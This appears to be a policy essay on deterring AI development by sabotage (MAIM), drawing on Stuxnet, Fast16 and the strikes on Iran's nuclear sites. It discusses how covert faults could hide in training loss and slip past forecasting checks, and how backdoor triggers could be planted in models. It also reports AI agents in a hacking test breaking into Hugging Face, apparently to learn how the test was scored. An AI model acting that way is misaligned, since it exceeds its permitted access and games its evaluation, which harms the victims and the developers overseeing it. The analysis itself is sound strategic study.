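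Putting the centrifuges at Natanz underground probably did not protect them either. Israeli bombs did not appear to pierce the underground hall, according to Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025), but Israel also hit the power supply and other support facilities outside it. The Institute judged that the loss of electricity had probably damaged the centrifuges.

Fordow lay under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of mountain, according to CISAC's *The US Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Sites*. Israel had no bomb that could reach it from the air, so the attack had to wait for American bombers carrying much heavier weapons. Burying the site made it harder to attack and drew a larger power into the war, but it did not prevent serious damage.

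Facilities that Iran's enemies couldn't locate may have survived better. One candidate is the enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors never saw, although the bombing hit tunnels where diplomats believe it is, according to Al-Monitor. Iran has also kept digging. After saboteurs damaged a centrifuge workshop in 2020, Iran told the IAEA that it would put everything in tunnels inside a mountain. This led to the Pickaxe Mountain site, which inspectors have never entered. In September 2026, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi reported movement around the site but had no concrete information about what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

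Many of Iran's thirty facilities did different jobs, such as converting or enriching uranium, so losing one could hold up the rest. An AI developer's data centers are more interchangeable, but they are also harder to hide. Centrifuges are small and use little electricity. CSIS gives the area of the Fordow enrichment plant as about 54,000 square feet, which is less than a football field. A frontier data center needs thousands of times more power than such a plant, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that has to be removed.

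### What would burial cost an AI project?

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this difference when they argue that data centers are hard to bury. But they describe the burden of protection only in general terms and don't estimate how much money or how many months it would take.

The delay from building underground seems likely to hurt more than the expense. As a rough illustration, suppose burial added a year to the two years that an American data center typically takes to build. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for ordinary delays, losing that year would cost a site about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. The digging would cost extra, but a government could pay for it. During that year, however, a rival whose compute doubles every nine months would increase it 2.5-fold. A bunker approved today would open near the end of 2029, and the AI Futures Project expects the decisive events well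 before then.

The developer could keep training on the surface while building the bunker, but it might finish its most important work before the bunker was ready. The underground site would also need power lines and cooling equipment, some of it outside, as at Natanz. Linking surface sites is much cheaper than building underground. Epoch AI estimates that the network costs less than 1 percent as much as the data centers.

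The threat of sabotage can slow a project down even if no attack comes. Delaney notes that the United States might be able to defend itself against sabotage, but that the time, effort and money required could let China catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja count this as a success for deterrence.

### Would dispersal make an attack less likely?

Wildeford and Delaney think spreading training out might defeat a strategy of strikes, because an attacker that doubts it can succeed has less reason to risk a war. They describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress and commit to massive retaliation. They admit that this is risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines.

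Hendrycks and Khoja expect a heavily protected, secretive race to lead to "panic and uncontrolled escalation". A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, has little hope of catching up by itself. They argue that if it also lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models, it might prefer an outright preventive war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion from a more neutral position. They think deterrence by sabotage deserves study but expect it to be temporary, because better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually let projects go beyond today's frontier without big data centers. They worry most about a project that can withstand cyberattack and covert sabotage, because a rival could then threaten it only with missiles. If the project were also hidden, the rival might fire at an unrelated data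 center.

Dispersal by itself doesn't quite create that situation. It mainly protects against a few physical strikes, and sites that run the same software remain open to the same cyberattack, so rivals might turn to quieter methods against a dispersed project. Dispersal combined with very good security is the dangerous case, and a government serious about protecting a project would want both.

If quiet methods failed, the attacker would have reasons to act sooner, more widely or more violently:

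- A rival that saw new sites going up, or a tunnel being dug, might strike before the work was finished. An unsigned comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests threatening any project that tries to build a large underground data center. Trump's threats against Pickaxe Mountain follow much the same logic.
- It might attack something that all the sites need. Chip factories were already the more effective target for an attacker with time to spare, and dispersal makes them more attractive still.
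- It might use weapons that make the number of sites irrelevant. The most extreme action on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, meant to disable electronics across a continent. He considers it the least likely.

David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that attacks on scattered hardware would probably only slow a project. He had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in the tabletop exercises he had joined, where the United States and China sabotaged each other freely, though he calls the sample limited. He thinks the threat of delay alone won't deter a state that expects to win or lose everything, so the attacker would have to add broader punishment. He would move the red line instead of the data centers, and draw it at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, which outsiders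 can watch more easily. But that would forbid a great deal of ordinary business long before anyone had built a dangerous system.

The disagreement depends largely on how frightened the attacker is. A government that only wants a commercial or military edge would probably give up on a target that had become too difficult, but one that believed its survival was at stake would look for a bigger weapon. MAIM assumes the second kind of government, so anyone who accepts its premises should expect dispersal to make a crisis worse. Wildeford and Delaney doubt those premises, so it is consistent for them to be more tolerant of hardening.

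### Could states agree to stay vulnerable?

Supporters of MAIM want to avoid the problem by keeping projects "visible and vulnerable", in Hendrycks and Khoja's phrase. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states that valued stability might agree to centralize their compute even when they no longer needed to, disclose how much they had and what they were using it for, and refrain from hardening it. Delaney lists related measures for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race, including building data centers far from cities and military sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

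As a partial precedent, great powers have deliberately accepted vulnerability even when their survival was at stake. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited defenses against nuclear missiles so that each country stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. The treaty lasted thirty years.

The obvious objection is that the leader in AI has far more to lose from such a deal than either superpower did in 1972. The two had roughly comparable arsenals when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and each kept its weapons, whereas an American president would be agreeing to leave the country's AI lead open to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance, and that domestic opponents would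 call the deal a surrender to blackmail. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002, when it wanted missile defenses more than the agreement.

A leader might still accept if it feared losing control of its own AI more than it feared its rival, or if the rival offered limits of its own in return. But weak cybersecurity would be a strange promise, because it would let in thieves and other criminals as well as the other signatory's spies, and the strategy that proposes MAIM also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

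Concentration would be easier to promise than to verify. Companies prefer large campuses anyway when they can get enough electricity. Inspectors could confirm that a declared campus had no bunker or missile defenses, but they would have much more trouble showing that its owner had not built another campus elsewhere.

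## What does Stuxnet show about secretly degrading a training run?

Someone who can quietly alter an AI project's software can sabotage it even if the project has a bunker or a second campus. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to try this before anything more visible. They describe insiders or hackers interfering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody knows why. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

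### The operation at Natanz

The United States and Israel created Stuxnet to slow Iran's enrichment and give negotiations more time, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The code damaged centrifuges a few at a time while showing their operators normal readings. The attackers hoped that Iran would blame its own engineering. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that it did and that Iran had fired people, according to an Iran Times report on his book.

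The preparation took years. In November 2005 the developers registered internet domains for controlling the code, and early the next year they tested it in the United States. President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results. In the fall of 2007 a Dutch mole installed the code on machines in Iran, where it went unnoticed for about three years.

In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used inspectors' reports to find that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, after the number installed had peaked at 8,692. Up to 10 percent of these centrifuges broke in a normal year, so Iran lost roughly as many in a few months as it would in a bad year. They called the link to Stuxnet preliminary because badly made parts could also have caused the losses.

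The code spread to computers outside Natanz and crashed some of them, which led to its discovery. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger says President Obama let the operation continue after learning of the escape, and that a new version brought down 1,000 centrifuges a week later. The dates are hard to reconcile, since inspectors had recorded a loss of about that size by February 2010 and security researchers identified Stuxnet only that summer.

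### How long did it delay Iran?

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from two years to no time at all. The Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, according to Sanger's reporting in the Atlantic Council's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, although some experts inside and outside the government were skeptical. Rebecca Slayton puts the delay at less than three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), saw at best a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment. Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and thinks the attack may even have been a net benefit to Iran.

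The lower estimates fit the production figures better. Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose while it was replacing the centrifuges, and its stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Losing 1,000 of 8,692 centrifuges for a year would reduce output by only about six weeks' worth. A delay of 18 months is plausible only if Iran would otherwise have installed many more machines or run them much better. That is possible, since the centrifuges were producing far less than their design allowed, but they were also unreliable before the attack. The 18-month estimate also came from the government that ran the operation.

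Slayton argues that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. Breaking into computers is fairly cheap, but damaging particular machines requires people who understand them, and intelligence was the main expense. The operation may still have been worthwhile, because she also finds that both sides valued Iran's program at much more than they spent on attacking or defending it. A government that fears a rival's AI project enough would probably accept similar costs.

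### A closer precedent

Stuxnet broke machines, but a training run is a calculation, so a less famous piece of malicious code called Fast16 is a closer precedent. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) was the first published analysis of it and dated its main components to 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* then established that the code falsified the results of simulated nuclear explosions. Engineers misled by those results might have spent months trying to fix a sound design.

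David Albright, a physicist who has followed Iran's program for decades, is confident that Iran was the target and thinks the code could have been very disruptive. But no public evidence shows how the engineers reacted or whether they lost any time. Symantec notes that experts might have spotted inconsistencies in the results.

Stuxnet and Fast16 both depended on detailed knowledge of the target, faults that looked like ordinary failures, and operators who couldn't quickly check what they were seeing. An attacker could learn the details of an AI developer's systems more easily than those of Iran's, but the developer could also check for sabotage more quickly than Iran could.

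### Knowing the target

Much of the knowledge needed to run a centrifuge plant is tacit, which is why Slayton thinks the attackers needed human spies. A training run is easier to study remotely because its code, settings and logs are all on computers, and the staff discuss their problems in workplace messages like those that Cathedral's agents accessed at Anthropic.

What a spy learns about a training run goes out of date quickly. Symantec found that Fast16 covered up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers followed their target's updates for years. AI developers change their training software constantly, and a run lasts only weeks or months. An attacker that started preparing when the run began would probably be too late, so it would need lasting access to the developer. That access might also let it steal the weights, and it might prefer theft to sabotage.

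### Hiding among ordinary failures

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training runs give an attacker cover because their results are hard to predict even when nobody interferes. Ordinary faults could also hide sabotage. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day, so one more a day would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

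But a ninth interruption would also cause very little delay. Meta's run still made progress more than 90 percent of the time, because its engineers had automated most of the recovery. To delay a run usefully, an attacker would have to cause many more failures than usual, and the developer would notice the lost time. Even slowing a 100-day run by 10 percent would add only 11 days.

Corrupting the result is a more serious threat. Developers can partly guard against it by training much smaller models first and using their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to forecast the large run's loss. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. If a large run's loss were well above the forecast, its developer would look for a fault.

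A small shortfall in performance might pass for bad luck, though, and could be equivalent to losing a large share of the compute. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. If that still holds, a model whose loss is too high by a fraction x is as good as one trained with (1 + x)⁻²⁰ of the compute. The table shows what this would mean if the developer's compute doubled every nine months.

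| Unnoticed increase in loss | Share of training compute wasted | Growth in compute lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 1.3 months |
| 1% | 18% | 2.6 months |
| 2% | 33% | 5.1 months |

These figures are rough, because the exponent comes from models far smaller than today's and doesn't account for reinforcement learning. But they somewhat support the argument that a training run can hide sabotage. A fault that raised the loss by only 1 percent could delay a developer longer than a strike on a fifth of its data centers would in the earlier model if new supply continued. The attacker would have to keep the fault small enough to escape notice, but wouldn't know how accurate the developer's forecasts were without still better intelligence.

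A forecast also fails as a check if the same fault affects the small runs it is based on. Fast16 spread across its target's network, so an engineer who repeated a simulation on another infected computer would have got the same wrong answer. SentinelOne points out that checking the calculations on a separate system would have exposed the error. An AI developer could likewise repeat a small part of its training on isolated machines. Repeating 1 percent of a run costs about 1 percent as much as the full run, a small expense for a project that governments might want to sabotage.

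### Catching the fault and going back

At Natanz, operators relied on readings that the attackers had falsified. AI developers monitor the loss throughout a run and test the model periodically. If they find a fault, they can resume from a checkpoint saved before it began. Google did this about 20 times in 2022 while training its PaLM model, whose loss sometimes jumped for no obvious reason. Each time, engineers resumed from a slightly earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data.

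The time lost to a hidden fault depends mainly on how soon somebody notices it. If a developer tests its model every week and each test has a 50 percent chance of revealing the fault, finding it will take two weeks on average. If each test has only a 10 percent chance, it will take ten weeks on average, and there is a 23 percent chance that a 100-day run will finish first. Going back would then mean losing all the training since the fault began, plus the time it took to find the cause.

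Iran had to build new centrifuges, while an AI developer can repeat a corrupted calculation on the same chips. In *The Economics of Cyberwar*, Bellovin distinguishes systems that can do irreversible harm from those where people can correct the damage. For the second kind, Bellovin thinks rapid recovery is an acceptable second choice to strong defense. A training run is mostly of the second kind. Even if an attacker ruined all of a 100-day run, repeating it would take a little over three months, about half the delay that Delaney counts as effective. The attacker could try again, but the developer would now be looking for sabotage.

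### A model nobody trusts

If an attacker only slows a training run, the developer still gets the model it wanted, but later. A corrupted model may arrive on time and pass its tests but make subtle mistakes, or misbehave when it meets a trigger the attacker planted. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove triggers they had put in their own models. Nobody can yet examine a large model's weights and certify that they are free of tampering.

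Suspicion alone could therefore slow a rival down. Zero Day reports that Stuxnet kept doing harm after its discovery, because Iranian engineers began to suspect sabotage whenever they hit a glitch. At Meta's rate of nearly eight interruptions a day, stopping the run for an hour to investigate each one would take up about a third of each day.

Finding an intruder would be worse for the developer, which would have to decide which checkpoints it could still trust. If the intruder had arrived before the run began, the developer might trust none of them. It would then have to clean its systems, check its training data and start again, even if the intruder had changed nothing.

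How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions could probably tolerate some doubt about it. A government planning to let a model run its cyber defenses or design the next generation of AI systems would have much more reason to wait. A hidden flaw could affect every successor the model helped build, so distrust would probably cause the longest delay close to an intelligence recursion.

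An attacker could try to get this effect by falsely claiming to have tampered with a model. That would take little effort, but a credible claim would need some proof of access, which would help the developer work out how the attacker got in. A developer that feared losing the race might also use the model despite its suspicions.

If the tampering were real, that outcome would be dangerous for the attacker too, because a secretly corrupted model may be harder to control than the one its developer meant to build. A state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI should much prefer slowing or stopping a training run to corrupting the result. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss this risk when they list tampering with weights and training data among their proposed covert methods.

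### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

Stuxnet and Fast16 required rare experts, and Slayton found that skilled labor accounted for most of the cost of Stuxnet to both attacker and defender. AI systems can now do some of that work for either side. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews arguments that AI will favor attackers and arguments that it will favor defenders, and leaves the question open.

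The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Iranian hackers using AI to attack critical infrastructure. Cathedral's agents broke into Anthropic's systems quickly, but they were noticed. AI has also helped investigators. A SentinelOne researcher found a sample of Fast16 in 2019 but couldn't work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to analyze it. Their analysis came two decades too late to help the engineers whose results Fast16 was meant to falsify.

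OpenAI's agents already handle most of the training-run checks that researchers give them, but a saboteur would try to make the fault look routine.

None of this evidence concerns hidden sabotage of a training run, which is much harder than breaking in. AI probably helps the defender more than the attacker with this task at present. A developer can give its best unreleased model complete access to the code and logs and have it check the run day and night, while the attacker has only partial access and must avoid attention. The developer's advantage would shrink if the attacker had compromised the systems the checking model runs on, or corrupted the model itself.

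Developers could also tell each other about unexplained faults. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as the second most important task in AI security. One company might dismiss an odd fault as bad luck, but that would be harder if two competitors had seen the same thing.

The balance also depends on who attacks whom. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because serious attacks are so complex. If this also holds for AI-assisted attacks, the United States could degrade a Chinese training run more easily than China could degrade an American one. But MAIM requires the trailing state to be able to threaten the leader. China has capable hackers, and its open-weight models trail the best American ones in cyber skills by only months, so its disadvantage today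 is probably modest. That disadvantage could become much larger in an intelligence recursion if the leading American developer kept its newest models to itself and used them to guard its training.

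## Does secrecy keep sabotage from provoking retaliation?

Stuxnet's planners wanted Iran to blame its own engineers, and a government that doesn't know it was attacked has no reason to retaliate. Few such secrets last, but secrecy may still help prevent retaliation after the victim works out what happened, as long as neither government publicly acknowledges the attack.

### Why a victim might say nothing

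This theory comes from *Secret Wars* (Carson 2018), a political scientist's study of how powerful states secretly take part in foreign wars. Its most striking case is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots fought American ones over North Korea and American intelligence soon found out. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019), a review of the book, recounts that the CIA reported as many as 30,000 Russians in the war, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Moscow hid its involvement, and Washington kept the secret for about half a century.

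Carson's explanation is that both governments wanted to keep the war small. Hawks at home can push a leader into a bigger war, and each side can misjudge how far the other means to go. Secrecy reduces both dangers. People who haven't heard of an attack can't demand revenge for it, so their leader can let it pass without losing face. An attacker that keeps its attack secret also shows its rival that it cares enough to act but doesn't want an open fight.

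Secrecy can prevent retaliation even when the attack is an "open secret", which many people know about but no government admits. Once a leader has publicly accused another country, voters and allies will expect a response, so staying silent makes it easier not to retaliate.

The political scientist John Schuessler writes in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020) that Carson's theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions Carson examined. But these were interventions in other countries' wars, which the great powers could accept losing. Schuessler doubts that the same restraint would hold if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, because the stakes would be too high. If the stakes in superintelligence are as high as MAIM's proponents believe, the theory is least reliable in the situation that worries them most. It fits better with minor sabotage early on, while AI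 still looks like one rivalry among many.

Secrecy also limits the size of an attack. Dan Reiter, another contributor, points out that a covert intervention has to be fairly small, so it may not be enough for the mission. In the delay model used earlier, an attacker would need to destroy at least 37 percent of a rival's compute to delay the rival by six months, and nobody could hide an attack that large.

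### Syria, 2007

Israel planned its attack on Syria's reactor to avoid humiliating Syria into retaliating. In *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) describes how the Israeli military consulted psychologists who had profiled President Bashar al-Assad for years. They argued that he might not retaliate if Israel didn't claim credit. Israeli officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial". The air force flew a narrow strike rather than a wide one, and Israel asked Egypt and Jordan to say nothing. Vice President Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role in building the reactor, but Secretary of State Rice persuaded the administration to stay silent.

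Syria announced that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions on empty land. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building. The intrusion was public, but both governments hid what Israel had destroyed. Syria did not retaliate, and in February 2008 it began indirect peace talks with Israel.

American officials explained their own silence that April, in a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They had feared that if the news got out, "Syria would feel great pressure to retaliate", but by then they thought the risk had receded. Israel did not confirm the strike until March 2018.

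This is good evidence for the theory, because the Israelis made their prediction before the strike and it came true. But it doesn't prove that secrecy restrained Assad. Syria still did nothing after Washington released photographs of the reactor, perhaps because seven months had passed since the strike or because Assad never wanted a war with a stronger neighbor. He had also stayed out of the fighting in Lebanon in 2006. The Israelis didn't rely on their psychologists, either. The military was preparing for Syrian retaliation at the time, according to its own statement in DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*.

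Assad also had reason to keep quiet, because complaining about the loss of the reactor would have meant admitting that he had broken his obligations to the IAEA by not reporting it. The site was in a remote desert, and very few Syrians knew what it was. Even so, the secret nearly came out before the strike. Ynetnews' *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* reports that an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about the reactor, which pushed the cabinet to act quickly. A company that trains an AI model has usually broken no treaty and has little reason to deny that the model exists, though a secret government project would be more like Syria's reactor.

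### Iran after Stuxnet

Iran did respond to attacks on its nuclear program, though the sequence of events allows several explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | Security researchers identify Stuxnet |
| November 2010 | President Ahmadinejad admits that malicious software caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges |
| April 2012 | Malware hits Iran's oil industry |
| June 2012 | *The New York Times* describes the American and Israeli operation behind Stuxnet |
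| August 2012 | An attack destroys data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco |
| September 2012 | Floods of junk traffic block the websites of several American banks |

The National Security Agency blamed Iran for the last two attacks in an internal April 2013 document, *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*. The document said intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. But American intelligence officials reportedly thought at the time that Iran was responding to economic sanctions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Denial of service attacks against U.S. banks in 2012–2013*. The NSA's phrase could refer to sanctions, sabotage or both.

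If Iran was retaliating for sabotage, the timing partly supports Carson. Iran had known about Stuxnet for two years, and Ahmadinejad had played it down. The large attacks came within three months of the newspaper story, when Iranian leaders could no longer treat the damage as a minor technical problem. However, the malware in Iran's oil industry explains the attack on Saudi Aramco just as well, since the two closely resembled each other. The NSA took the resemblance as a sign that Iran was learning from attacks on itself, so Iran may have spent part of the two-year gap building its skills.

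Iran also hid its role in the bank attacks, which a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians whose employers worked for the Iranian government (U.S. Department of Justice, *Seven Iranians Charged for Conducting Cyber Attacks Against U.S. Financial Sector*). The attacks had gone on for more than 176 days, but neither country went to war over them.

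Secrecy didn't prevent retaliation in this case, though it may have helped limit it. Iran struck banks and a Saudi oil company, which were easier targets than the agencies that had attacked it. A government that secretly sabotaged an AI project should expect similar retaliation, and it might have to wait years to be confident that it had avoided it.

### Can a hidden attack deter anyone?

MAIM can deter a state only if that state believes sabotage is likely, and secrecy makes that belief harder to establish. An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation has reason to hide its identity and, if it corrupts a training run, to hide that an attack happened at all.

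Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and they doubt that MAIM can meet this condition. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, or the attackers could be a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of disruption can deter a state no matter who causes the disruption.

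The reply is right about denial in the narrow sense, since a good lock can deter a burglar who doesn't know who fitted it. But he does need to know the lock is there. While Iran believed its centrifuges were breaking by themselves, Stuxnet could slow enrichment but not deter anyone from enriching.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want more than obstruction. They hope that a red line at an intelligence recursion will push rivals toward safer methods. For that to work, the rival has to believe that restraint will spare it. Suppose a state can pursue a restrained project worth 1 or cross a red line and pursue one worth 2, and that sabotage would wipe out the value of either:

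| Chance of sabotage if the state holds back | Chance of sabotage needed to deter it from crossing |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% |
| 40% | More than 70% |
| The same as if it crosses | No chance short of certainty is enough |

An anonymous attacker will probably leave its victim near the bottom of this table. The victim can't ask the attacker what would make the sabotage stop, and has no reason to trust a promise from an unknown source. If several states might be responsible, none of them can promise restraint on behalf of the others. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe escalating acts of sabotage as a way to "communicate rising discomfort", but the victim can hardly respond if it doesn't know who is sending the message. Their reply therefore covers sabotage that simply blocks a project, but not the bargaining over red lines that is meant to make MAIM stable.

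An attacker might combine secrecy with deterrence by telling only the rival's leaders what it did. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that covert action can convey a state's intentions to an adversary, and give President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an example. A government could interrupt a training run for a day or two and then privately explain why. The rival's leaders would know which government had acted, what it wanted, and that it could do worse, but their public would know nothing. This seems to me the best available way to combine the two.

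Privately admitting the sabotage to the victim has two weaknesses. The message is a confession, which the victim can publish if that suits it better than silence. The victim's government must also be able to keep the attack quiet, and in AI others may find out before the government does.

### Could anyone keep an attack on an AI company quiet?

Staff at a private AI company would usually discover the damage, and a government that wanted to keep it secret would need the cooperation of the company's customers, investors and lawyers. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires companies listed in the United States to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can grant a delay for reasons of national security, which would give officials some time to decide what to do but would not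 postpone disclosure for ten years.

How much outsiders could see depends on the target. Customers notice within minutes when a popular AI service stops working, but they wouldn't notice a fault in a training run. The developer could blame a late or disappointing model on ordinary technical trouble. Fast16, the code that falsified nuclear simulations, went unexplained for about two decades. Quiet interference with training is therefore the sabotage most likely to stay secret, but it won't deter the victim's leaders if they don't notice it either.

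Many outsiders also investigate intrusions for a living or out of interest. Winter-Levy thinks Carson gives too little attention to commercial satellites, social media and private investigators. When the research group Bellingcat unmasked the Russian agents who had poisoned a former spy in England, British officials reportedly learned some of its findings only shortly before the public did. AI companies attract even more of this scrutiny from security firms and journalists. After Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems, the two companies soon argued about it in public.

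Leaks can also come from the attacker's side. *The New York Times* attributed its account of the Stuxnet operation to participants. They talked despite President Obama's worry, reported in The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), that any American acknowledgment would help others justify their own attacks.

China could probably keep an attack on its own data centers quieter than the United States could, since it controls its press and has more power over its companies. If China sabotaged an American company, the news would probably get out, and the American president would then face the public anger that secrecy is supposed to prevent. That anger might be greater if the president had tried to hide the attack. In Goddard's roundtable, Jessica Weeks points out that leaders who conceal attacks risk looking weak, and that voters in a democracy may also feel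 deceived.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. No government had ordered the intrusion. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face quickly disclosed that it had been hacked. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that the hacking took place between July 9 and 13 and included more than 17,600 separate actions. On July 16, while it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data, the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the whole intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system".

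Working out who had done what took longer. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) traces how the account changed. A detailed reconstruction came out on July 27, and Hugging Face corrected it three days later. The company said that the maintainers of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, were not involved and that an unknown third party had set up some of the software the agents had used. The incident involved two American companies, at a time when no international crisis was under way and no one had reason to suspect an act of war.

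Now suppose the victim had been a Chinese developer. Investigators in Beijing would have traced a sophisticated intrusion to a leading American AI company and had to guess whether Washington was behind it. Their guess would depend heavily on the political situation. Suppose that in a normal year Chinese AI companies suffer four accidental intrusions by American agents and one deliberate one, all of which look alike. Each then has a 20 percent chance of being deliberate. If deliberate intrusions increase to one a month during a crisis, the chance rises to 75 percent, even though the evidence in each case is the same. An American denial would hardly change the estimate, because Washington would deny a deliberate attack too.

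Accidents can also make restraint easier, because a government that would rather not retaliate could blame real sabotage on a malfunctioning agent, much as Assad described a reactor as an empty building. But the same ambiguity would make sabotage less effective as a warning, since the victim could sincerely mistake it for someone's failed experiment. Small acts of sabotage will be harder to recognize as warnings as agents escape from tests more often.

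The United States and China have begun to prepare for such incidents. On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". In mid-November the two governments were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. The channel is meant to cover serious incidents involving each country's models.

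The channel should work best for incidents like a runaway agent. The agent's country of origin could admit responsibility early, help stop it and hand over the company's logs, which would be much more convincing than a denial. The channel would be less useful after deliberate sabotage, because a government that wanted to hide its role would use it to lie. A government could also use it to send a private warning by explaining what it had done, though neither government has suggested that purpose. Sabotage by human hackers might not count as an incident involving a country's models.

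Officials also have to answer when the other side calls. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both governments agreed that the balloon was China's, whereas after secret sabotage they might not agree on who was responsible.

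## What changes when the target is a commercial industry?

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, but outsiders can tell those uses apart much more easily in the nuclear case. Governments license nuclear plants, and IAEA inspectors track the material in countries that have promised not to build weapons. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, far below weapons grade, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same centrifuges can make both kinds of uranium, though, and reaching reactor grade takes about two-thirds of the work of reaching weapons grade. Even so, the distinction was clear enough for attackers to use in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants and left its power reactor at Bushehr alone.

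AI has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level, which helps distinguish civilian from military material. The chips that train a model can also serve hospitals, banks and armies, and the models are just as hard to classify as civilian or military. The American military reportedly kept using Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, during its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. An attacker would therefore struggle to bomb the military part of the industry and leave the rest running.

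### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

The best evidence of what happens when a state attacks commercial data centers comes from Iran's drone strikes on three Amazon facilities on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, confirmed direct hits on the two sites in the United Arab Emirates and said that a drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune. Water from firefighting added to the damage. The outage disrupted a dozen core cloud services, according to GDN Online's Reuters-based report, *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down, though the bank did not directly blame AWS. Four days later, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in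 the Cross-Hairs*).

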